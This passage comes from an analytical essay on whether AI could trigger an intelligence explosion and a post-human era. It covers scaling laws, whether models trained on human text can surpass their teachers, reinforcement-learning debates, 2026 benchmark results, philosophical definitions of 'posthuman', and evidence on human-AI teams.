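The strength of the loop can also change over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of AI capability combines. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the research that machines can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The model treats research tasks as complements, so efficiency without new capabilities eventually stops helping. For example, a company with a million programmers and nobody able to choose a promising experiment would gain little from a second million. The model does not include shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

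Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven progress to produce "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computing by nine-tenths lowers the total from 100 to 55. Eliminating the process saves only another five. AI may improve the first process rapidly for a while, but further improvement then makes little difference until AI learns to improve the second. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

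An acceleration could also be limited to some abilities. Repeated self-improvement requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, and machines might become superb at those while improving slowly at work whose results are harder to check. In Chalmers's terms, G, the capacity that drives self-improvement, would explode without a similar explosion in H, the other cognitive capacities we care about.

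All of these calculations hold the supply of chips constant, but companies are likely to add more. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which make better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a growth model from 2026, combines this economic loop with the technological one and finds that together they can offset diminishing returns to ideas. An explosion might therefore happen even if AI could never cause one without more chips. It would probably be slower, because it would require building factories and power stations.

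## Whether scaling leads beyond human intelligence

Developers have improved language models mostly by scaling them, which means making them larger, training them on more text and using more computation. None of this depends on a machine that can redesign itself. If scaling can produce a model more intelligent than any human, that model would be the first machine that Good's inference requires.

### What a scaling law states

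A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its prediction error is higher the less probability it gave to the token that did come, averaged over a large body of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error falls along a smooth curve as models, training texts and computing budgets grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a more detailed formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

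$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the error, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. *E* is a floor that the error approaches but never reaches. Researchers find *E* and the other constants by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes this method as widely used.

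A developer with a computing budget *C* has to divide it between a larger model and more text. If the developer always finds the best division, the formula reduces to the simpler one in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025):

$$L = E + \frac{a}{C^{b}}$$

*Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) gives Hoffmann's exponents as 0.34 for *α* and 0.28 for *β*, which makes *b* about 0.15. The table applies this to a hypothetical model whose error starts 0.4 above a floor of 1.7. The last column converts the error into the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token.

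| Computation | Error above the floor | Total error | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.10 | 12.2% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 15.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 16.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 17.4% |
| without limit | 0 | 1.70 | 18.3% |

Multiplying the computation by 100 halves the part of the error that scaling can remove. Removing nine-tenths of that part would take about three million times as much computation.

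These exponents are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from Hoffmann's plots and found that the published constants don't fit the data. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann's team probably ran fewer than 500. Better constants change how fast the error falls, but it still falls towards a floor.

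Nothing in the formula marks a human level, and the curve doesn't bend at one. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines the floor as the entropy of the process that generated the text, meaning the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal predictor. For example, even an ideal predictor couldn't be sure from a novel's first line what the heroine's sister is called. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at predicting text than even small language models. Those models could hardly write a coherent essay, so predicting text as well as a human doesn't make a model as intelligent as one.

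### From lower error to more skill

A scaling law supports a forecast of superintelligence only if lower error brings more skill, the skill keeps rising past the human level, and it then goes far beyond that level.

Hoffmann's team tested the first step by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but was trained on over four times as much text, and its prediction error was lower on every part of a large test collection. It also scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. Forecasters had expected the best score to be 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year later. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

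Lower error usually brings more skill, but it doesn't guarantee improvement in a particular subject. The error is an average over all kinds of text, most of which requires no rare ability. Suppose learning to follow a certain type of proof reduces a model's error by one unit on one token in 100,000. The average error then falls by 0.00001, too little to notice on a graph. This problem grows as models improve, because the error that no model can eliminate makes up a larger share of the total. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) acknowledges that at large enough budgets every way of training looks equally good by this measure.

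We have to look at the tests themselves to find a human level, and even a single test may have more than one. On MMLU, the average human rater scored 34.5 percent, while human experts scored an estimated 89.8 percent. Chinchilla scored well above the average rater and well below the experts.

### The ceiling argument

Many people think the second step fails because of what language models learn from. Their argument runs as follows:

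1. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote.
2. This training gives it only the abilities it needs for predicting that text.
3. Predicting what a person writes takes no more ability than writing it.
4. So a language model can at best match the people who wrote its training text.

Yudkowsky rejected the third premise in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Someone can write "3233, 53, 61" after a single multiplication, but a model given only "3233" must factor it to predict the rest. If the primes had hundreds of digits, no known method could do this on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Similarly, scientists can copy their results from an instrument, but a model has to work out how the experiment turned out to predict them.

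He also points out that a model has to predict human errors. Someone who could reliably predict your mistakes would probably understand the subject better than you do. If that person were an actress playing you, she would make your mistakes on stage, but she wouldn't necessarily be as prone to them herself.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky went too far in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* when he wrote that the model's task is harder than being a human. One commenter replied that brains also predict what they are about to see and hear, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. Yudkowsky agreed, and explained that he had only meant to answer the argument that models trained on human text cannot exceed human intelligence. Another commenter saw no reason to think that existing kinds of model, with limited size and data, would ever predict well enough for any of this to matter.

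The second objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main point, but it narrows what we can conclude from it. Prediction rewards superhuman ability, so the training task doesn't limit a model to human ability. A model may still be unable to acquire superhuman ability, and in the case of very large primes it almost certainly can't.

A predictor can also have abilities that its output doesn't show. A model that perfectly predicts weak chess players should play weak chess, just as the actress would. So even if the ceiling argument is wrong about a model's hidden abilities, it could still be right about its output.

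### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this last claim in *Transcendence* (2024). They assumed that several experts face the same situations and contribute equally to the training data. A perfect imitator of the whole group performs exactly as well as the experts do on average, so it can't beat the best of them.

A model trained to imitate players can beat them if it imitates them less faithfully. A setting called temperature controls how often a model chooses its less likely options. At a temperature of 1, it follows the probabilities it has learned, and near zero it almost always chooses the most likely option. Suppose that each player in a given position finds the right move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of six blunders, each with a probability of 10 percent. A model that copies these players blunders 60 percent of the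 time. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the right move, as though the players had voted. If 60 percent of them made the same blunder, the model would almost always play that blunder instead.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on records from about a billion games on the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a set limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The model learned to predict the next character in a game's written record, without being given a board, the rules or any score for good play. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

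At a temperature of 0.001, the models that learned from players rated below 1,000 and below 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. They outplayed everyone they had learned from, but only at low temperatures. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the model avoided a serious mistake.

The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better players make less varied mistakes, so a vote removes fewer of them. They found some support for this in the games, where players' moves in common positions varied less when the rating limit was higher.

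These results show that a system trained only to predict human games can play better than any of the people who played them, so the ceiling argument's conclusion is false as a general rule. But a rating of 1,500 is ordinary amateur strength, and Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert could not.

Voting is also only one way for a model to outdo its teachers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their writing answered over 80 percent of questions correctly. A model can also gain from specialists who write mostly about what they know, because it learns law mainly from lawyers and medicine mainly from doctors. It may then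 beat all of them on an exam covering both subjects without knowing more law than the best lawyer.

The remaining way is to combine what different people know. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, a model that has learned both facts may be able to name the founder's birthplace, which neither expert could do. Good scientists often combine knowledge in a similar way, by applying a method from one field to another. This seems the most likely way for a system trained on human text to find something new, though answering a two-step question is much easier than making a scientific discovery.

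### Learning from checkable answers

Since 2024, developers have relied less on imitation. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The model doesn't need a human solution to copy, so the ceiling argument doesn't apply. AlphaZero surpassed human chess players by a similar method.

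In 2025, researchers disputed whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before this training ("base" models) and after it on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem. When both had dozens or hundreds of attempts, and one success was enough to count the problem as solved, the base models caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics test, a large base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts.

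Such a reversal follows from simple arithmetic. If a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem, it solves 2 percent of them with one attempt each, but about 92 percent with 128 attempts each. A trained model that always solves 70 percent of the problems and never solves the rest scores 70 percent in both cases. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose a few of them. Other researchers call this "sharpening".

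Wen, Liu and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that many of the base models' successes are lucky guesses, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They used another AI model to judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection by reading the solutions to 25 very hard problems that the base model had solved, and they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Guessing also can't explain the results in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

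More recent studies have found sharpening outside mathematics too. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of models on tasks that require many steps and the use of tools. In an online shopping test with 128 attempts at each task, further training raised the share of tasks that one model always completed from zero to 26 percent, but it also raised the share it never completed from 12 to 44 percent. The models' developers haven't fully disclosed their methods, so some of the effect may come from training other than reinforcement learning.

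Evidence on the other side often depends on how many attempts the base model gets. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained research agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in 16, and concludes that the agent gained new abilities. But Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so 16 may be too few. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) argue that training only sharpens the model. But the small model they studied solved 94.5 percent of problems in 256 attempts before training and 96.9 percent after, and sharpening alone shouldn't have raised that figure.

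The hardest problems are difficult to learn from through reinforcement learning because, when every attempt fails, all receive the same mark and the marks don't show which attempt was better. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by showing models a few worked solutions to problems near the limit of their ability. Their method raised the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. However, the worked solutions came from a teacher, so the method is better evidence that a weak model can approach a stronger one than that the strongest model can surpass itself.

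A model might also learn to solve hard problems by practicing on easier ones. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It would find the whole solution about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If practice on shorter problems raised its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, it would solve the long problem about 12 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in roughly this way. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger puzzles with structures they hadn't practiced. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, training extended a model's ability to link steps only if the model had already seen a few examples of linked steps.

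The example of the 20 steps suggests that "already in the base model" is a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce any solution, so a claim about what a model can already do needs some limit on attempts. Sharpening can therefore bring a large practical gain. Even if the base model sets a limit, nobody has shown that it is at the human level. Most of these studies used small or medium-sized models that anyone can download, and the leading companies' models may behave differently.

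### What the tests of 2026 measured

Scores have risen fastest on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best system scored about 5 percent when the test appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

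The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Errors on that scale can't explain most of the rise, because a perfect system could still have scored 58 percent if 42 percent of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly.

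It's hard to say which humans Astra surpassed. Specialists in different fields wrote the problems, so probably no single mathematician could solve nearly all of them. But each specialist already had an answer to the problems they wrote, and the score doesn't measure whether Astra understands any one field better than they do. Like the model that learned from both lawyers and doctors, Astra could beat every individual by covering more fields.

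ARC-AGI-3 is better for finding tasks that ordinary people still do more reliably than AI. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, while the best AI score at the launch in March 2026 was about half a percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

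The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the fair figure for comparing models, because it tests them all in the same way. The higher figure is also reasonable for a comparison with people. People use their working memory when they play a new game, and it seems arbitrary to exclude a machine's memory only because engineers supplied it separately. Whether Astra trails ordinary people at these games therefore depends on whether we test the model alone or the whole system.

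METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this the model's 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for its GPT-5 (2025). In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

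That last figure is only a lower bound. METR estimates a model's horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time, by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The best models now complete so many of the tasks that too few hard ones remain to locate that point. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and it described its June 2026 figures as not robust. A correction in March had also lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The trend is clearly steep, but its latest values are imprecise.

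Even so, long horizons count against an argument of LeCun's that a commenter on Yudkowsky's post set out in 2023. According to the argument, each token a model writes may take it a little further from the human text it learned from, so its errors should pile up until the output makes no sense. Suppose a 16-hour task takes 1,000 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it. To succeed half the time, a model would have to make fewer than one uncorrected error per 1,400 steps. So either leading models make very few errors or, as seems more likely, they notice and correct many of them.

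These results are strong evidence that language models can do better than an ordinary person at some tasks, and that superhuman performance is possible outside board games. They don't show that any model is more intelligent than people in general. Each test covers only a few kinds of task, with answers that a program can check, and somebody would still have to choose how much each kind counts. A time horizon can't show it either, because METR measures tasks by how long people take to do them, which excludes any task that no human could complete.

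### From above the human level to far above it

The third step, from somewhat above the human level to superintelligence, has the least evidence behind it. Hoffmann's team estimated that optimally training a model with ten trillion parameters would take about 22,500 times the computation used for Gopher, and 216 trillion tokens of text. On the exponents above, that model would still have about a fifth of the removable error of the best model that could be trained with Gopher's computation. Nobody knows what abilities depend on removing that last fifth. They might include a deep understanding of physics, or mostly a better memory for obscure names.

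More text from the same people may not help much either. Voting among experts removes their errors, but it can't supply an idea that none of them has had. Combining their knowledge can produce new ideas, and a model that had read everything might find many useful connections that no human has had time to notice. It is unclear how capable this would make the model.

Reinforcement learning does not depend on human authors in this way. Where a computer can check the answers, a model could keep improving long after it surpassed everyone who might have taught it. It would lack that feedback in work like preventing wars, where nobody can quickly test an answer.

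## What a post-human era is, and whether enhanced humans would begin one

Even if a machine surpassed every human, by scaling or in some other way, people could still disagree about whether the human era had ended. Vinge put "post-human era" in the title of his 1993 essay but never defined it. The phrase can mean at least four things:

1. Humans are no longer the most intelligent beings.
2. Humans no longer direct events.
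3. Humans have died out, or descendants very unlike them have taken their place.
4. Nobody today can understand the future in the terms people now have.

Greater-than-human machine intelligence, machine control of society, human extinction and a future that baffles people today don't always occur together. A machine could outthink every scientist and still do only what a committee of people asked of it. Machines no more intelligent than an office clerk could end up running most companies and governments if there were enough of them. An epidemic could kill everyone and leave no successor. A farmer from 1300 would have found a modern stock exchange baffling, but humans built it and own it, so a future that baffles people today needn't be post-human.

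If "post-human era" means only a time when humans are no longer the most intelligent beings, the first greater-than-human machine begins one by definition, even without an intelligence explosion. That claim is easy to defend but implies very little about what would happen to anyone. Under all the other meanings, a further argument is needed to show that such a machine would begin a post-human era.

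### How Vinge uses the phrase

Vinge writes in his abstract that people will soon have the means to create superhuman intelligence and that the human era will end "shortly after". He must mean more than a change in who is most intelligent, since that would happen as soon as superhuman intelligence was created. He also calls the event a point where "our models must be discarded", which is a claim about what people can understand. He writes that a month or two after the event, "We will be in the Post-Human era."

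Later he asks how bad this era could be and lists extinction as one possibility, so "post-human era" can't itself mean extinction. In the best future he can imagine, people who chose to stay as they are would be treated kindly, and might even have "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Since they would only appear to be masters, the phrase here implies that ordinary humans no longer direct events. By the end of the essay he is more worried about the loss of separate, lasting selves than about humans losing their central place.

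Vinge's inference that minds more intelligent than ours would be beyond our understanding is weaker than it looks. He reports that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", but this is evidence about what novelists could imagine in 1993. He also predicts that post-human minds would communicate far faster than speech allows, that knowledge and memory need never be lost, and that some notions of ethics would still apply. He seems to believe that the future would be very strange but still partly understandable.

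### Bostrom's posthuman person

Other writers apply "posthuman" to individuals. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, suspects that the word causes more confusion than clarity. He therefore defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. The general central capacities he lists are healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition (including memory, reasoning and the appreciation of music or humor) and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to people and events).

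One such capacity is enough to make someone posthuman, so a woman who stayed in perfect health until she was 300 would qualify even if her mind remained ordinary. A country full of people like her would contain no greater-than-human intelligence, so the human era in Vinge's sense would continue.

Bostrom describes how someone might become posthuman in small steps. At first you concentrate better, your knee stops hurting and you watch less television, all within the normal human range. By your 170th birthday you have invented new art forms, and you talk with your friends in a language that grew out of English and expresses thoughts unenhanced people can't have. Beyond that, Bostrom says, we become less able to imagine such a life. *Transhumanist Values* compares us to chimpanzees, who can't grasp human ambitions or philosophies. It also calls a posthuman a "radically enhanced human", which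 makes posthumans a kind of human.

He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He deliberately does not address whether becoming posthuman is feasible or how it would affect society, including any conflict between humans and posthumans. Whether the human era would end depends on those questions, so someone could accept all his arguments and have no opinion about whether it would.

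### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, objects that Bostrom's definition covers only beings with greater capacities. Our descendants might gain abilities we have no concept of while losing some that we value. Roden imagines beings who share thoughts directly in a rich format that doesn't use language. They might lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express, such as that snow is white. It would be odd to call this an enhancement, but these beings would be very different from us.

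He defines posthumans by their relation to a system he calls the Wide Human. It consists of biological humans together with the languages, cities, laws, machines and domestic animals that depend on them and on which they depend. Something belongs to it as long as it relies on the system to keep functioning and contributes something in return. On this definition a toothbrush is a "wide human". A descendant of the system, whether biological or artificial, is posthuman if and only if:

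1. it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
2. it descends from such a being.

This claim, the disconnection thesis, doesn't mention intelligence, and Roden considers a disconnection conceivable even if superintelligence is impossible. The thesis also doesn't require humans to have an essence, meaning a property that every human must have. Roden compares disconnection to a new species splitting off from an old one, which biologists can describe without saying what either species essentially is.

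By Roden's definition, a machine that outperforms every scientist isn't posthuman while people still have to build its chips and run its power stations. If the machine took over and gave the power-station staff their orders, humans would no longer direct events, but there would still be no posthumans, because the machine would depend on the staff. If some altered people settled a distant planet and never needed Earth again, they would be posthuman, but life on Earth might go on as before, so posthumans could exist without a post-human era.

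The definition also seems too broad. If engineers altered a crop to survive weedkiller and it then spread along roadsides on its own, it would have left the human system because of a technical alteration. Few people would call it posthuman. Roden could exclude it by requiring a posthuman to have purposes of its own, but he would then have to say which beings have purposes.

Roden's other main claim is that nobody can work out in advance what a disconnection would be like. He infers that people have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman, since only then could anyone judge whether such lives are good. This is a strange reason to go ahead with something that might be irreversible. Roden replies that a strict rule against uncertain outcomes would forbid almost every technology, while a milder rule would require evidence of harm, and that evidence may not exist until the process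 is under way. His reply shows that a precautionary rule is hard to apply here, but it doesn't make the risk more acceptable.

He is more optimistic than Vinge about understanding posthumans. He argues that if there is no human essence, there is no fixed set of things that humans are essentially unable to understand. He adds that disconnection might be partial, leaving some beings who could think in both formats and interpret for the rest of us. The possibility of interpreters is a good point, but the argument about essences is less helpful, because people might never understand posthumans even if no human essence prevents it.

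### Intelligence amplification before Vinge

Vinge's favorite outcome was for humans to become their own successors, which he hoped might happen through intelligence amplification (IA). The idea was already decades old. The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby discussed it in his 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He suggested that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right answer from many possibilities, and that a machine might amplify a person's power of selection much as an engine amplifies the strength of their arms. Suppose an engineer writes a test for a good design and a machine uses it to check a million designs. Choosing one design in a million is equivalent to about 20 yes-or-no choices, none of which the engineer made individually.

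Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, turned this into a research program in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He treated a person as one part of a system that also includes language, tools, methods and training, and he wanted to redesign the whole system. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people try to write with it. He suggested that if every pencil had been that hard to use, people would have written less and thought differently.

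Vinge's version was broader because he counted every improvement in people's access to information, or in how they communicate it, as in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. He suggested projects ranging from better software for group work to direct links between computers and the brain. He thought a link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve, he thought, might carry a million bits per second but would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. He thought IA was easier than AI because humans have already evolved solutions to the hardest problems.

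If every improvement in access to information counts as an increase in intelligence, however, then even getting a library card counts, and it is hard to say when amplification has produced something greater than human.

### The problem of the baseline

Whether an intelligence is greater than human depends on what counts as the human level. If people with implants, drugs or excellent software still count as human, amplifying human intelligence can never produce greater-than-human intelligence, because even the cleverest of them would still be human. But if the standard is an unaided human brain, people may have passed it thousands of years ago. Almost nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but a schoolchild can do it with a pencil. Roden points out that this ability comes from learned routines and inherited systems of numerals, because our innate sense of number doesn't extend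 that far.

Vinge's example of IA, a person with a PhD and a good workstation, has this problem. If the pair is a human with a tool, it isn't superhuman. If it counts as a new and greater intelligence, then superhuman intelligence already existed when Vinge was writing, and the human era had not ended.

Chalmers noted that enhanced people will count as human for some time, so in one sense they won't have greater-than-human intelligence. He therefore defined the term relative to "current human standards", and he counted a mind with nonbiological parts as artificial. Under these definitions, a sufficiently intelligent person with a brain implant would be AI+, his term for greater-than-human AI.

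He included "extended minds" among these systems. In a 1998 paper, the philosopher Andy Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He always carries it, consults it without hesitation and trusts what he finds. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people and is therefore part of his mind. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that something can interact closely with a mind without being part of it.

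If Clark and Chalmers are right, very few people have a purely biological mind, and Otto already has an artificial one under the stipulation. That alone doesn't make him AI+, because an artificial mind also has to exceed current human standards to qualify. But Chalmers doesn't specify whether those standards include the tools people currently use. This matters because someone with a search engine easily beats a person without one on a general knowledge test, but only equals others who have one.

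The best baseline depends on what someone wants to conclude. Good's inference needs a system that outperforms the teams of people and computers that already design machines. A PhD with a workstation did not exceed that baseline in 1993, because such teams were ordinarily made up of people with that equipment. Writing greatly expanded what people could do, but the acceleration it caused took thousands of years. Comparing a new system with an unaided human brain makes it easy to call the system superhuman, so the label is little help in predicting what will happen next.

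A fixed baseline also matters when change is gradual. Suppose enhancement makes each year's best thinkers 3 percent better than the previous year's, on some agreed scale. If "current" always means last year, nobody ever greatly exceeds a current human. If it means 2008, when Bostrom's paper appeared, the best thinkers of 2108 are about 19 times better than the best current humans. They would not have become posthuman in any particular year, just as the Industrial Revolution did not begin in a single year, but the difference between 2008 and 2108 would be obvious.

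### Whether enhanced people would still be human successors

If amplification made some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and they still counted as human, then humans would still be the most intelligent beings and would still direct events, though that might be little comfort to everyone else. One of Vinge's informal reviewers warned him that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but he ended up unsure. He wrote that because people evolved to treat competition as deadly, a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

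He also doubted that enhanced people would stay recognizably human. A mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, so anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to keep enlarging their mind. Eventually they might feel little connection to the person they used to be. In that case, amplification would lead to descendants very unlike us even if it succeeded and harmed nobody.

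This argument applies only to extremely long lives. Children also grow into adults with very different minds, and we don't usually say that the adult has replaced the child. But a child grows into a kind of mind that already exists and that other adults can understand, while an enlarged mind might be understood only by other enlarged minds.

### Human-computer chess teams

Many people hope that amplification will keep humans involved because a person and a machine together will outperform the machine alone. In his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected such partnerships to make the main advances for a fairly long period, but he was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually do the best thinking.

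Vinge suggested in 1993 that chess tournaments should admit human-computer teams, to find out what a person could add to a program that already beat almost everyone. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played such a match in 1998. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. *The Rise and Fall*, a history of these teams, quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats both a powerful machine alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

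The experiment continues in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows them to use chess programs, or engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* calls the human-engine partnership in opening research a "centaur", and says that contests between the best human and an engine stopped being meaningful in 2005. People could still contribute after that. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes a game in which the engines' top choice at the time was a line that won a pawn but led to a certain draw. He found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017, he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with another new move, which he had thought of himself and checked by computer.

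Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and he owed one of the wins to a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth with twelve more wins than losses. In one game of the 32nd final, Edwards took 37 moves to force his opponent to advance a pawn, as his plan required. The next stage would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. He now thinks such slow maneuvering may be the main hope left for human players. His favorite defense had become a liability, and he said in American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that players must not let their own preferences lead them into inferior openings.

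In the 32nd correspondence chess championship, 119 of the 136 games were draws, according to an article quoted on Slashdot. In an unofficial count, a user in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* found 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd, and no wins among the first 13 finished games of the 34th. The user concluded that humans no longer make a competitive difference. A former highly ranked player disagrees in the LessWrong discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, saying people can still look for mistakes in opening books and compare the advice of several engines.

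The draws don't show whether people still contribute, because both players in every game have engines. They would draw just as often if each person contributed a little and the contributions canceled out. Chess is also probably a draw with perfect play, so once engines rarely make mistakes, even a useful human idea may not change the result. A better test would match teams of a person and an engine against engines playing alone. Work such as designing AI systems may have no similar limit, in which case people could remain useful for longer.

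According to Edwards, though, people still added something to chess engines for at least twelve years after the engines surpassed them. Chess therefore did have Licklider's period of partnership, which seems to be nearly over.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

Controlled experiments cover many more kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

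On average, the human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of sixty years of hopes for human-AI partnership, calls this a "performance paradox".

The average hides large differences:

| Type of case | Team compared with the better partner alone (*g*) |
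|---|---|
| People choose between set options | −0.27 |
| People create something open-ended | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| The person is better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI is better alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this can happen. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, an equally accurate AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

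The hotel team had enough useful information. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 88 percent of the time, so somebody who always knew which of them to believe would easily beat the AI. But a person who can't recognize a fake review is also likely to have trouble recognizing a wrong answer about one.

Part of the average loss may be a statistical artifact, because picking the better of two measured scores favors whichever was higher by chance. If the person, the AI and the team were all equally good, and each score came from 50 people or test runs, this selection would make the team look worse by about 0.08. That is too small to explain a *g* of −0.23 or −0.54.

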